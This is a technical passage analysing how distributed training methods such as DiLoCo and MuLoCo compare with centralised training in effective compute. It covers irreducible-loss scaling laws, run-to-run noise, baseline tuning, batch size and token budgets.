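Epoch AI describes going from 1 to 8 nodes as equivalent to a 1.5-fold decrease in training compute, which makes q about 0.67. It cites two tables in the paper by Charles and colleagues but doesn't show the arithmetic, so its method is unclear. "From 1 to 8" suggests a one-replica DiLoCo baseline. On that baseline, the local slope gives a decrease of about 1.37-fold at 2.4 billion parameters and 1.45-fold at 1.3 billion, and the joint law gives 1.63-fold. A rounded 1.5 is a reasonable summary of that range, but it is too high for the eight-replica run at 2.4 billion parameters when the baseline is data-parallel training.

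A distributed run of 10²¹ FLOP is equivalent to 7.9, 6.7 or 6.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of centralised compute under penalties of 1.26, 1.5 and 1.63 respectively. Part of this spread comes from the choice of baseline, either ordinary data-parallel training or one-replica DiLoCo, and neither is obviously wrong. A regulator's existing figures probably refer to data-parallel runs. But a developer with a single data centre could also use one-replica DiLoCo, and then the higher penalty is the fairer comparison.

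### Adding an irreducible loss

A pure power law implies that loss would fall to zero with enough compute. The Chinchilla formula has a floor, the irreducible loss E, and only the part above E falls as compute increases.

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes simpler. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that when the exponents for model size and data are equal, the two terms merge into one, leaving a single power of N plus E. Compute grows as N² along this path, so

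L(C) = E + K × C^−γ

where K is a constant and γ is half the exponent on model size. Solving for the compute that reaches a loss ℓ gives

C_cen(ℓ) = (K / (ℓ − E))^(1/γ)

Dividing the centralised compute at ℓ_cen, the data-parallel loss, by the centralised compute at ℓ_dis, the distributed loss, cancels K and leaves the compute penalty:

1/q = ((ℓ_dis − E) / (ℓ_cen − E))^(1/γ)

With E = 0, this is the formula for a pure power law. When the two exponents differ, as they do in most published fits, γ is half their average, with each exponent weighted by its term's contribution to the loss at that point.

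The constant E affects the compute penalty in two ways. Raising E makes a given gap in loss a larger share of the loss that compute can still remove, which raises the penalty. But a curve with a higher E needs a larger γ to fit the same measurements, which lowers the penalty. Working out the net effect requires real values of E.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.6934 in the Chinchilla study. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit using 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours in a published graph. They got E = 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03, and found two reasons for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged their errors instead of summing them, so their fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. They had also rounded the exponents in the published paper, and the more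 precise values appeared only as comments in its source file.

Both fits are for text other than C4. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a fit to the C4 runs in the Chinchilla study, with equal exponents of 0.353 and an E of about 1.869.

The table uses each value of E to convert the gap between losses of 2.326 and 2.351 into compute. The "own γ" column uses the exponents that came with that E. The next column keeps E but refits γ so that the curve passes through the data-parallel losses at 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters. The last column uses the refitted curve to convert the same 0.025 gap for a centralised run that has reached a loss of 2.0.

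| Source of the curve | E | Penalty, own γ | Penalty, refitted γ | Same gap at a loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, data-parallel | 0 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 2.30 |

At the measured point, the two effects nearly cancel. Raising E from zero to 1.869 increases the refitted penalty only from 1.26 to 1.29, because all four curves pass through the same two measurements and the answer lies between them. The curves separate further along. At a loss of 2.0, the same 0.025 gap corresponds to 31% more compute with no floor and 130% more with the highest floor. The gap there may not still be 0.025, depending on how it changes with model size.

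### Common ways to get the constant wrong

E and γ must come from the same fit. Combining the replication's E of 1.8172 with the pure power law's exponent of 0.0457 gives a penalty of 2.86, while combining E = 0 with the replication's γ of 0.178 gives 1.06. An analyst can easily make either mistake by taking one number from a paper on DiLoCo and the other from a paper on scaling laws.

A published law also shouldn't supply the centralised loss. For 2.4 billion parameters and 48 billion tokens, the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.333 and the one by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts 2.339. Both are within 0.013 of the measured 2.326, but subtracting them from the eight-replica loss of 2.351 gives gaps of 0.018 and 0.012 instead of the measured 0.025. The C4 fit predicts 2.380, which would make the distributed run look better than the centralised one. Using the rounded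 constants printed in the Chinchilla paper raises the predicted loss by 0.04, which is more than the quality gap. The safe procedure is to measure the gap with matched runs and use the law only for the slope.

### How well anyone knows the floor

The runs by Charles and colleagues give a rough check on the loss floor E. They also trained a 10-billion-parameter data-parallel model with 17 times the compute of the 2.4-billion-parameter run, and it reached a loss of 2.090. The pure power law through the 1.3- and 2.4-billion-parameter runs predicts 2.04, so the curve does seem to flatten. The refitted curves with floors of 1.693, 1.817 and 1.869 predict 2.10, 2.11 and 2.12, and a floor of about 1.6 would match the measured loss. This is only suggestive, because the 10-billion-parameter model's settings were predicted from smaller runs instead of swept. A better-tuned run would have a lower loss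 and would point to a lower floor.

Estimates from other data vary more widely. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to their C4 runs gave an E of 0.41 when the runs followed a set of fixed tokens-per-parameter ratios, and 1.13 when model sizes and token counts varied more freely. A variant of the formula that allows for repeated text gave 3.09 for the first design and almost exactly zero for the second. The 3.09 is well above the 2.326 that Charles and colleagues measured on C4, so it can't be treated as a property of the text. E is whatever constant makes the rest of the formula fit, and small models with losses far above the floor provide little information about where it is.

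The fitted constants also depend on how researchers count parameters. In one robustness test, Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to, or subtracted it from, the parameter count of every model in the Chinchilla data, as might happen if a team included or left out the embedding layer. E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897 and the exponent on model size from 0.199 to 0.481. Refitting γ to the two data-parallel runs with those extreme values of E gives penalties of 1.28 and 1.29. The floor E and the exponent trade off against each other in the fit, which makes E hard to measure but also means its exact value matters little close to the data.

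Researchers use the same conversion to rate improvements in model design. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a new way for a model's later layers to draw on the output of earlier ones, and fitted the formula with E = 0.72 to four model sizes. The new design lowered the loss by 2.7% at the largest size, and averaged over the four sizes it reached a given loss with 1.58 times less compute. As with DiLoCo, a difference of a few percent in loss corresponds to a difference of tens of percent in compute.

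They gave every design the same floor and fitted the other constants separately. For distributed training, the shared floor matters only in the catch-up reading, because the worth reading uses only the centralised curve. If distributed training had a slightly higher floor, it could not reach some centralised losses with any amount of compute, and the catch-up penalty there would be infinite. The runs by Charles and colleagues show no sign of this, though their losses stay far above any plausible floor.

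### Noise between repeated runs

Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses because their starting parameters and data order are random. A penalty calculated from one run per method includes this noise, and the steep conversion from loss to compute magnifies it. Near a loss of 2.33, an error of 0.001 in the loss gap changes the penalty by about 1%. Rounding the published losses to three decimal places can alone cause an error this large.

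Estimates of the noise differ by a factor of about 40.

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model across five runs on 200 million tokens.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.0002 to 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separate samples of a billion tokens, depending on the batch size and other settings.
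- *Straight to Zero* (2025) covers the case most like the runs by Charles and colleagues, a 111-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Across five runs the loss hardly varied, except at the highest learning rates, where training sometimes became unstable.

The gap is a difference between two noisy runs, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of one run. If the standard deviation per run is 0.0032, the uncertainty in the penalty is about 4%, and a range of two standard deviations around 1.26 runs from 1.16 to 1.38. If it is 0.008, the uncertainty is about 11% and the range runs from 1.02 to 1.57, so the penalty could be almost nothing. The 0.008 figure comes from a model with less than one token per parameter, so it probably overstates the noise in the runs by Charles and colleagues. The uncertainty in their penalty is more likely to be a few percent.

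An error of even a few percent in the multiplier is enough to obscure the effect of using a small number of replicas. The four-replica penalty of 1.06 is only about one and a half standard deviations from 1 if the noise is 0.0032 per run, and the two-replica run's apparent gain of 3% could easily be chance. Picking the lowest loss from each sweep also biases the comparison, because the lowest of many noisy results is partly luck and the DiLoCo sweeps had an extra setting to vary. Repeating each of the best runs four times with new random seeds would halve the uncertainty, but it would not bring 1.26 and 1.63 closer together, because that difference comes from the baseline and the fitted formula.

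## The centralised baseline and how well it is tuned

An effective-compute multiplier compares two particular runs, so q rises if the distributed run is tuned better and falls if the centralised run is, even though the FLOP counts stay the same. Choosing a different kind of centralised run can change q even more, as the original 2023 DiLoCo experiments show.

### Two baselines in one experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas that merged every 500 steps. At each step, every replica processed its own full batch of 512 text sequences, so the distributed run used eight times the compute of an ordinary run with the same number of steps.

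Two other centralised runs used eight times the compute. The large-batch run made each batch eight times bigger with the same number of updates, while the many-updates run made eight times as many updates at the same batch size. The elapsed times in the table count training steps but not communication.

| Run | Compute | Elapsed time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
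| Large batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| Many updates | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The ordinary run and the many-updates run give two points on a centralised curve. The logarithms of their perplexities give losses of 2.787 and 2.689. DiLoCo's loss is 2.709, so it achieved about 79% of the reduction in loss between the two runs. On a logarithmic scale of compute, 79% of the way from 1 to 8 is 8^0.79, or about 5.2. DiLoCo used 8 units of compute and was equivalent to a centralised run using 5.2, so q is 0.65.

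On the same curve, the large-batch run was worth only 3.5 units, so DiLoCo's compute was worth about 1.5 times as much as that run's. Extending the large-batch curve itself, which falls more slowly, gives a multiplier of 1.9, because large-batch training would need about 15 units to reach DiLoCo's perplexity. However, this estimate extrapolates well beyond the team's actual runs.

The same DiLoCo run is worth 1.5 times its compute when compared with the large-batch run, but only 0.65 times when compared with the many-updates run. Douillard and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo with eight workers performs as well as fully synchronous training, which is true only for the first comparison. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) later reported a consistently higher loss with eight workers than with standard training.

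Both multipliers are approximate. Real loss curves flatten, so a centralised run would probably reach a perplexity of 15.02 with less than 5.2 units, which would put q slightly below 0.65. The eightfold difference in compute also seems to cover only the 64,000 steps after a shared warm start of 24,000 steps. Including the warm start reduces the difference to about 6.1-fold and changes the multipliers to 0.69 and 1.4.

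The large-batch baseline may also be weaker than it had to be. Douillard and colleagues searched over the outer optimiser's settings but list only one inner learning rate, 0.0004. Larger batches usually work better with higher learning rates, so retuning the baseline might have closed some of the gap.

### Elapsed time or best use of compute

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy hardly improves each step. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Developers accept this because larger batches let them use more chips at once and finish the run sooner.

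The large-batch baseline shows a developer with a deadline whether the same chips would have produced a better model in the same time if they had all been in one data centre. In the 2023 experiment they would not have. The many-updates baseline is a measure of efficiency, showing how good a model anyone could have trained with the same number of FLOP. Such a run needs an eighth of the chips but takes eight times as long.

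A regulator might prefer the many-updates baseline, since compute thresholds are set in FLOP and usually don't depend on the length of a run. But a developer who could finish in three months is unlikely to spend two years on the same model. The most useful baseline is probably the best centralised run that a developer could finish in an acceptable time. In the 2023 experiment, q for this baseline would lie between 0.65 and 1.5.

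Douillard and colleagues acknowledge the efficiency loss and explain that the outer optimiser's updates effectively come from too large a batch, while shrinking the batch on each replica would make the replicas unstable. In the extreme case of 64 replicas, their test used 64 times the ordinary compute and reached a perplexity of 14.96, worse than the many-updates run achieved with eight times the compute. Against that baseline, q is about 0.09.

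Charles and colleagues found similar effects in larger models at a fixed token budget. Doubling or quadrupling the batch made data-parallel training much worse but barely affected DiLoCo with one replica. As the batch grew, data-parallel training fell behind DiLoCo with two and four replicas, and eventually with eight. Comparing the methods at one large batch size could therefore put q above 1 for eight replicas, whereas comparing each at its own best batch size gives 0.79 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

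Larger batches do not always reduce quality. In the scavenging experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, data-parallel training with a batch four times larger for half of the computation scored 60.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 60.1 with the normal batch. The loss in quality depends on how far the batch exceeds the critical batch size, which is the largest batch that still gives nearly the best quality.

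Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, count a batch size as acceptable if its loss is within 1% of the best. Between their two largest fully tuned model sizes, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute. A centralised developer who trains at the critical batch size to save time can therefore give up almost as much as Charles and colleagues lost by using eight replicas.

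### What one replica gains from the outer optimiser

Single-replica DiLoCo builds on the method in *Lookahead Optimizer* (2019), which keeps two copies of the parameters. An ordinary optimiser updates the "fast" copy for several steps. The "slow" copy then moves part of the way towards it, and the fast copy restarts from the slow copy's new position. Single-replica DiLoCo adds Nesterov momentum to the slow copy's moves.

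Douillard and colleagues found in 2023 that one replica with an outer step every 500 steps learned faster and ended with a better model than ordinary training. In Charles and colleagues' runs, this advantage in loss grew from 0.1% at 35 million parameters to 0.4% at 2.4 billion. The eight-replica q of 0.79 at 2.4 billion parameters already includes the outer optimiser's gain of about 9%, so the momentum hides part of the efficiency lost by splitting a run.

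A centralised developer can get the gain without splitting training across replicas. Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SNOO* that the single-replica version adds less than 1% to the time per step. They rate the method with a compute factor, which is the "worth" reading of q with AdamW as the baseline.

Their gains are much larger than 9%. On models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters trained on C4, the compute factor ranged from 1.4 to 1.69. In production runs at Meta of up to 10²³ FLOP, the team reports factors of 1.5 to 2.5, which tended to rise with scale. One of the large models had a 3.3% lower loss on a modified version of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 on their fitted curves.

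Baseline tuning may explain part of the difference between the results of Kallusky and colleagues and those of Charles and colleagues. In the C4 experiments, Kallusky and colleagues used the same AdamW learning rate for every model size and kept the batch at about 524,000 tokens, but tried 27 combinations of outer settings at each size. Since one-replica DiLoCo tolerates large batches better than AdamW, an unnecessarily large batch would exaggerate its advantage. Thérien and colleagues tuned the batch size for both methods and found a gain of about 8% in compute at 3.1 billion parameters, close to the 9% implied by the runs of Charles and colleagues.

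Tuning can't easily explain the production results, because the Meta team ran extensive sweeps of learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately for AdamW and for their method. Those results measure loss on benchmark questions rather than ordinary text, and the gains may be larger there. If a factor of 2 is right for large models, a centralised developer who leaves out the outer optimiser loses more compute than Charles and colleagues lost by splitting a run eight ways.

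### Sweeps and predicted settings

Charles and colleagues swept five outer learning rates for DiLoCo, which gave it more chances than data-parallel training to reach a low loss by luck. With five inner learning rates and four batch sizes, for example, data-parallel training would get 20 runs and DiLoCo would get 100 for each replica count. The larger search doesn't guarantee that DiLoCo will beat data-parallel training with one replica, because the team fixed the outer momentum at 0.9, so no combination in the grid reproduces data-parallel training.

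The extra setting, the outer learning rate, also takes fairly little compute to tune. Its best value rose with the replica count and the interval between merges, but it did not change with model size for models of at least 335 million parameters. If this pattern continues, a developer could find the best value on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

The team chose learning rates and batch sizes for the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models by fitting power laws to the best values for the smaller models and extrapolating. One version used separate laws for each replica count, and the other used a joint law covering all replica counts. The table gives the losses at 10 billion parameters. The q values are relative to the data-parallel loss of 2.090 and use the slope between the two largest data-parallel runs.

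| DiLoCo replicas | Loss, separate laws | q | Loss, joint law | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.103 | 0.83 | 2.086 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2.083 | 1.10 | 2.086 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2.098 | 0.89 | 2.096 | 0.92 |

For a single replica, whether DiLoCo beat data-parallel training depended on how the team predicted the settings. The two losses differ by 0.8%, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.27 in compute. That is as large as the eight-replica penalty at 2.4 billion parameters and much larger than the gap for four replicas at 10 billion. The settings were not far apart, since the joint law gives a learning rate about 25% higher and a batch about 15% larger, according to the published fits. Random variation between runs may explain some of the difference in loss, but probably not most of it.

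The data-parallel baseline at 10 billion parameters has the same weakness, and the team had only one law for it, because the joint law covers only DiLoCo. If its settings were as poor as the worse set for one replica, a better-tuned baseline would lower every q in the table by about a fifth. In the team's tests on the 2.4-billion-parameter models, the separate laws for DiLoCo predicted learning rates that were off from the best one by a factor of about 1.35 on average, and the joint law's predictions were off by about 1.2.

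### Muon in the replicas and in the baseline

Most of these comparisons used AdamW both as the inner optimiser and for the baseline. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Thérien and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon inside DiLoCo's replicas and called the result MuLoCo. They tuned DiLoCo, MuLoCo, and data-parallel training with each optimiser, on models of 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters.

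The table converts their results at 3.1 billion parameters into multipliers. For each optimiser, it uses the slope between the two largest tuned data-parallel models. The data-parallel losses were 2.145 with AdamW and 2.128 with Muon.

| Distributed run | Loss | q against AdamW | q against Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2.136 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 2.181 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
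| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 2.215 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| MuLoCo, 1 replica | 2.122 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| MuLoCo, 8 replicas | 2.155 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| MuLoCo, 16 replicas | 2.165 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

With eight replicas, q ranges from 0.60 to 0.91. The largest value comes from comparing the better distributed method with the weaker baseline, and the smallest comes from the reverse pairing. The multiplier can also change even if the distributed run stays the same. If centralised developers switch from AdamW to Muon, q for the eight-replica DiLoCo run falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

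Besides improving every run, Muon reduced the loss from splitting the work. With eight replicas, q is 0.77 when the distributed run and the baseline both use Muon, and 0.71 when both use AdamW. Thérien and colleagues found that Muon's updates on different replicas point in more similar directions than AdamW's, so less cancels when the replicas merge. Under Muon, the merged update was closer to the one a single replica would have made from the same data, and the difference grew more slowly as replicas were added.

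The tuning in this study slightly favoured the baselines. The team tuned the learning rate and batch size at every model size, but searched the outer learning rate and outer momentum thoroughly only at 416 million parameters and reused the results on larger models. With two replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 0.5% below that of data-parallel AdamW at 914 million parameters but 0.5% above it at 3.1 billion. Charles and colleagues had found that DiLoCo improved steadily relative to data-parallel training as models grew, for every replica count. Thérien and colleagues list differences in tuning, training data and the calculation of the final loss among the possible reasons for the disagreement.

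They then trained 15-billion-parameter models with settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. In further sweeps, they found that the batch size they had chosen as best for one-replica MuLoCo at 3.1 billion parameters was only a local minimum, so the 15-billion-parameter run probably used too large a batch. DiLoCo with 16 replicas used batches of 4.2 million tokens, twice as large as AdamW's, and finished in half as many steps.

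The team published two sets of final losses for these large models, perhaps because they smoothed only one. In one set, MuLoCo with 16 replicas has a loss of 1.917 and data-parallel AdamW has 1.887, so q is about 0.7. In the other, the losses are 1.902 and 1.901, so q is about 0.99.

### How tuning reverses rankings

Researchers ran into this problem with large-batch training before DiLoCo. In early experiments, models trained with large batches did worse on new data. Thérien and colleagues recount that in 2019 Shallue and colleagues traced those gaps to insufficient tuning, not to an inherent limit on batch size.

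*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* gives a more recent example, where the weakly tuned method is a competitor, NoLoCo, instead of the baseline. The Pluralis Research team reimplemented NoLoCo and ran it with two groups of settings. With settings adapted from NoLoCo's own paper, it reached a perplexity of 22.65, against 18.65 for DiLoCo, even though it merged twice as often. With DiLoCo's settings, training diverged after about 5,000 steps. The team suspects a missing component in NoLoCo's momentum but did not confirm this. Two groups of settings are too few to tell whether NoLoCo is weak or just badly tuned.

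Small changes to the outer optimiser can matter as much. Horoi and colleagues compared IsoLoCo, their method for adjusting the merged update, with a version roughly equivalent to using Muon as the outer optimiser. The Muon-like version had a 3.4% higher loss. Given the slope Charles and colleagues measured, that difference would correspond to about twice the compute.

Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute because the settings interact. Kallusky and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate, momentum and interval depend on one another and on the data, model design and inner optimiser, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. Researchers often have to tune this way anyway. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) studies a 150-million-parameter model with two replicas. The values it lists would make 5,400 combinations, and the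 team judged a full search computationally prohibitive even at that size. They tuned the inner learning rate first, then varied one or two of the other settings at a time.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison would give both methods the same model, data and token budget, with a stated limit on elapsed time for each. Researchers would then tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, with similar numbers of trials, and repeat the best runs with new random seeds. The centralised run should be allowed to use any technique that works in one data centre, including outer momentum and Muon. Plain AdamW is a reasonable baseline for comparing with existing AdamW models, but the multiplier should then be labelled as relative to plain AdamW.

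*Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) meets part of this standard because it ran the same search over the two settings that control AdamW's running averages for both its AdamW baseline and its DiLoCo runs. The paper's method, which Thérien and colleagues describe as a generalisation of single-replica DiLoCo, outperformed single-replica DiLoCo. So even single-replica DiLoCo is no longer the strongest centralised baseline available.

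Frontier developers might object that their own centralised runs aren't perfectly tuned. A sweep of 100 full-size runs for a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take 10²⁸ FLOP, so they too predict settings from smaller models. A perfectly tuned baseline would therefore make distributed training look worse than it does compared with the centralised runs it actually competes with.

This is a good reason to test both methods with predicted settings, but not to sweep one carefully and guess the settings for the other. Frontier developers have far more experience with data-parallel training than with DiLoCo at large scale, so their predictions for the centralised run are probably better. The first very large distributed runs may therefore have a lower q than the small-model sweeps suggest, and q could rise as developers learn which settings work.

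Predicted settings also make the multiplier less precise. If both sides of a comparison use them, a single pair of runs can't reliably distinguish an eight-replica penalty of 1.26 from no penalty.

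## Token budget and length of the run

Even when researchers tune both runs equally well, q depends on how many tokens the run processes and how they are divided among the replicas. The centralised loss curve flattens as tokens accumulate, so the same gap in loss corresponds to more compute in a long run than in a short one. The gap also changes, because replicas that merge rarely tend to learn slowly at first and catch up later.

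### Fixed steps and fixed tokens

Researchers compare replica counts using either a fixed number of steps or a fixed token budget. With a fixed number of steps, every replica trains on full-sized batches for the whole run, so eight replicas process eight times as many tokens as one. With a fixed token budget, the replicas divide the same total number of tokens between them. Charles and colleagues did this by splitting each batch between the replicas, so on a budget of 48 billion tokens, each of eight replicas processed 6 billion.

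In a fixed-step comparison, extra replicas improve the model without lengthening the run, but the extra compute doesn't appear on a graph of loss against steps. If M replicas reach a lower loss than one replica in the same number of steps, this proves only that their combined compute was worth more than one replica's, so q is above 1/M. For eight replicas, that means only that q is above 0.125.

The 2023 DiLoCo experiments fixed the number of training steps, and the eight replicas together processed about six times as many tokens as the single worker. Douillard and colleagues report that eight replicas improved on a single worker's perplexity by 4.33% for a 60-million-parameter model, 7.45% for 150 million and 7.49% for 400 million. They suggest that the gain grows with model size because larger models use extra tokens better and because their replicas interfere less when averaged. Only the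 second effect would raise q, and the experiment can't separate the two. Epoch AI estimates that going from one to eight nodes is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. That estimate comes from runs with a fixed token budget, which is why the same change looks like a loss there and a gain in the 2023 results.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports both kinds of comparison for a 2-billion-parameter model. In one set of runs, the team quadrupled the number of chips for half of the steps and kept the total number of steps the same, which raised total compute to 2.5 times the normal amount and lowered DiLoCo's loss by 1.30%. In the other set, they kept total FLOP the same, and the extra chips raised the loss by 0.23%. Judging by how fast loss fell with compute in the fixed-step runs, that increase is equivalent to using about 15% less compute.

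### What 64 replicas added in 2023

Douillard and colleagues also varied the number of replicas for the 150-million-parameter model. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. The shared warm start of 24,000 steps used 12.6 billion tokens, and each replica then processed another 33.6 billion over 64,000 steps. With eight replicas, the total is 281 billion tokens, or about 1,870 per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla amount of 20. Even the single-replica run used about 310 tokens per parameter.

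The table gives the perplexities for runs in which each replica had its own cluster of similar documents. The last two columns use the centralised curve from the earlier conversion of this experiment. That curve runs from a perplexity of 16.23 at 1 unit of compute to 14.72 at 8 units, where one unit is the compute of one replica after the warm start.

| Replicas (units of compute) | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity | Equivalent centralised units | q |
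|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 16.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 980 | 15.18 | 4.2 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1,870 | 15.02 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 3,660 | 14.91 | 6.1 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 14,400 | 14.96 | 5.7 | 0.09 |

Going from 8 to 64 replicas lowered perplexity by 0.06, so the additional 56 units of compute were worth about half a unit of centralised training. When Douillard and colleagues split the text between replicas at random, perplexity fell from 15.08 to 14.95, and the 56 units were worth about one unit. They describe this as diminishing returns beyond eight replicas, which is accurate for a developer who cares only about elapsed time, but q falls by a factor of seven.

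Some of that fall probably has little to do with merging. The 64-replica run processed about 2.2 trillion tokens of C4. Charles and colleagues later switched from C4 to the larger Dolma dataset for experiments that used at most 768 billion tokens, so the 64-replica run probably read the same text several times. A 150-million-parameter model may also have had little left to learn after 2.2 trillion tokens. Centralised training might also have gained little from using 64 units instead of 8, but nobody ran that comparison.

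### Why a flat curve makes conversions unstable

In the Chinchilla formula, training a model of fixed size on more tokens lowers only the last term, B/D^β, and the returns shrink quickly. With the constants that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 150-million-parameter model has a minimum loss of about 2.38, however many tokens it trains on. The last term adds 0.82 to this minimum at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.22 at 1,870 and 0.13 at 14,400.

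A gap of 0.01 in loss is therefore equivalent to about 4% of the tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, 17% at 1,870 and 32% at 14,400. Random variation between runs that would change the compute penalty by a few percent in a Chinchilla-style run can change it by tens of percent in a heavily overtrained one.

One variant in the 2023 experiments is an example of how little compute matters at this length. Eight replicas started from random parameters instead of the 24,000-step checkpoint. The total stayed at 88,000 steps, so the run processed 31% more tokens, but its final perplexity was about 0.1 worse.

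The conversion also depends on what a centralised developer would do with the extra compute. The q of 0.65 for eight replicas assumes the developer would train the same small model on more tokens. The eight-replica DiLoCo run used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a 150-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.709. Charles and colleagues used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.460. If model size and tokens grow together as they did in those runs, loss falls faster with compute, and the same loss gap between DiLoCo and the centralised run with eight times the updates gives a q of about 0.86. This figure is rough because the teams' setups differ, but most of the difference from 0.65 comes from the assumption about how the extra compute is used.

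### OpenDiLoCo at two lengths and two model sizes

In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with a 150-million-parameter model and no warm start. Their eight-replica DiLoCo run matched data-parallel training after 88,000 steps but not after 44,000. Data-parallel training reached a perplexity of 16.17 at the original batch size and 13.68 at eight times that size. On a curve between those two results, DiLoCo's perplexity of 13.73 gives a q of about 0.96. But the run used about 2,460 tokens per parameter, so it is weak evidence about shorter runs.

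Jaghouar and colleagues also tested a related set of runs that merged every 50 steps. When they plotted the results against the number of steps each worker took, every additional worker improved the model. When they plotted them against the total steps of all workers, which is roughly the compute used, the runs with more than one worker started out behind. They concluded that eight workers eventually produce a stronger model but do not speed up the early phase of training as data parallelism would. In the abstract of their workshop version, they write that DiLoCo "is not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for standard training.

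In the team's 1.1-billion-parameter runs, each of the four workers took 44,000 steps with batches of 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Together they processed 369 billion tokens, or about 336 per parameter. The conversions in the table below rely on the assumption that centralised loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two data-parallel runs.

| Run | Compute | Perplexity | Loss | Equivalent centralised compute | q |
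|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, original batch | 1 | 11.85 | 2.472 | 1 | 1 |
| Data-parallel, 4× batch | 4 | 10.52 | 2.353 | 4 | 1 |
| DiLoCo, H = 125 | 4 | 10.76 | 2.376 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 4 | 11.14 | 2.411 | 2.1 | 0.51 |

Both multipliers are probably a little high. A curve that flattens as the Chinchilla formula predicts gives 0.73 and 0.48 instead. The stronger baseline also used batches of 8.4 million tokens, and a centralised run with smaller batches and more updates might have beaten it.

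The longer interval lowered q by a third. Its shorter waits could have made up for a fall of only 17% over the team's intercontinental links, so the 125-step interval would have produced more effective compute per hour.

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the 500-step run did badly because of its length in tokens. Its batches were four times larger than those of the 150-million-parameter model, so each worker processed about a billion tokens between merges instead of a quarter of a billion, and the run had only 88 merges. They also saw it gradually closing the gap late in training, so a longer run might have had a higher q. An interval counted in steps doesn't mean much unless the batch size is also known.

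### Reading a curve before the run ends

Vladimir Nesov got a smaller penalty from the same experiment than the roughly 30% found by converting the final perplexities. In a comment on Jacobine's *INTELLECT-1 Release* (2024), a LessWrong post linking to Prime Intellect's announcement, he estimated that the H = 125 run used 20% more compute than a centralised run with the same perplexity, which makes q about 0.83.

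Nesov worked from the plotted training curves. A penalty of 20% means that the centralised run reached the DiLoCo run's final perplexity about five-sixths of the way through. But developers normally lower the learning rate during training, often following a cosine curve, which reduces the loss. A centralised run planned to end at the five-sixths point would have completed this decay and reached a lower loss. It could then have matched the DiLoCo run with even less compute, so 20% is probably too low.

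Hoffmann and colleagues found the effect large enough to distort scaling laws. A model on a schedule designed for 130 billion tokens has a higher loss at a much earlier point than a model whose schedule ends there. They argue that an influential earlier study used such mid-run losses, underestimated how well models do on less data, and so helped lead developers to build models too large for their token budgets. In one of their own analyses, they searched whole training curves for the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and every point they selected came from the last 15% of a run.

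The 44,000-step result for eight workers in OpenDiLoCo may have the same weakness. If Jaghouar and colleagues took it from the middle of their 88,000-step runs, it doesn't show how either method would do with a schedule that ended at 44,000 steps. A mid-run comparison may also favor the distributed run, because a DiLoCo merge averages parameters. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that averaging a model's parameters over many steps substantially lowers the loss while the learning rate is still high, and has some of the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The distributed run may therefore lose some of its advantage by the end of training.

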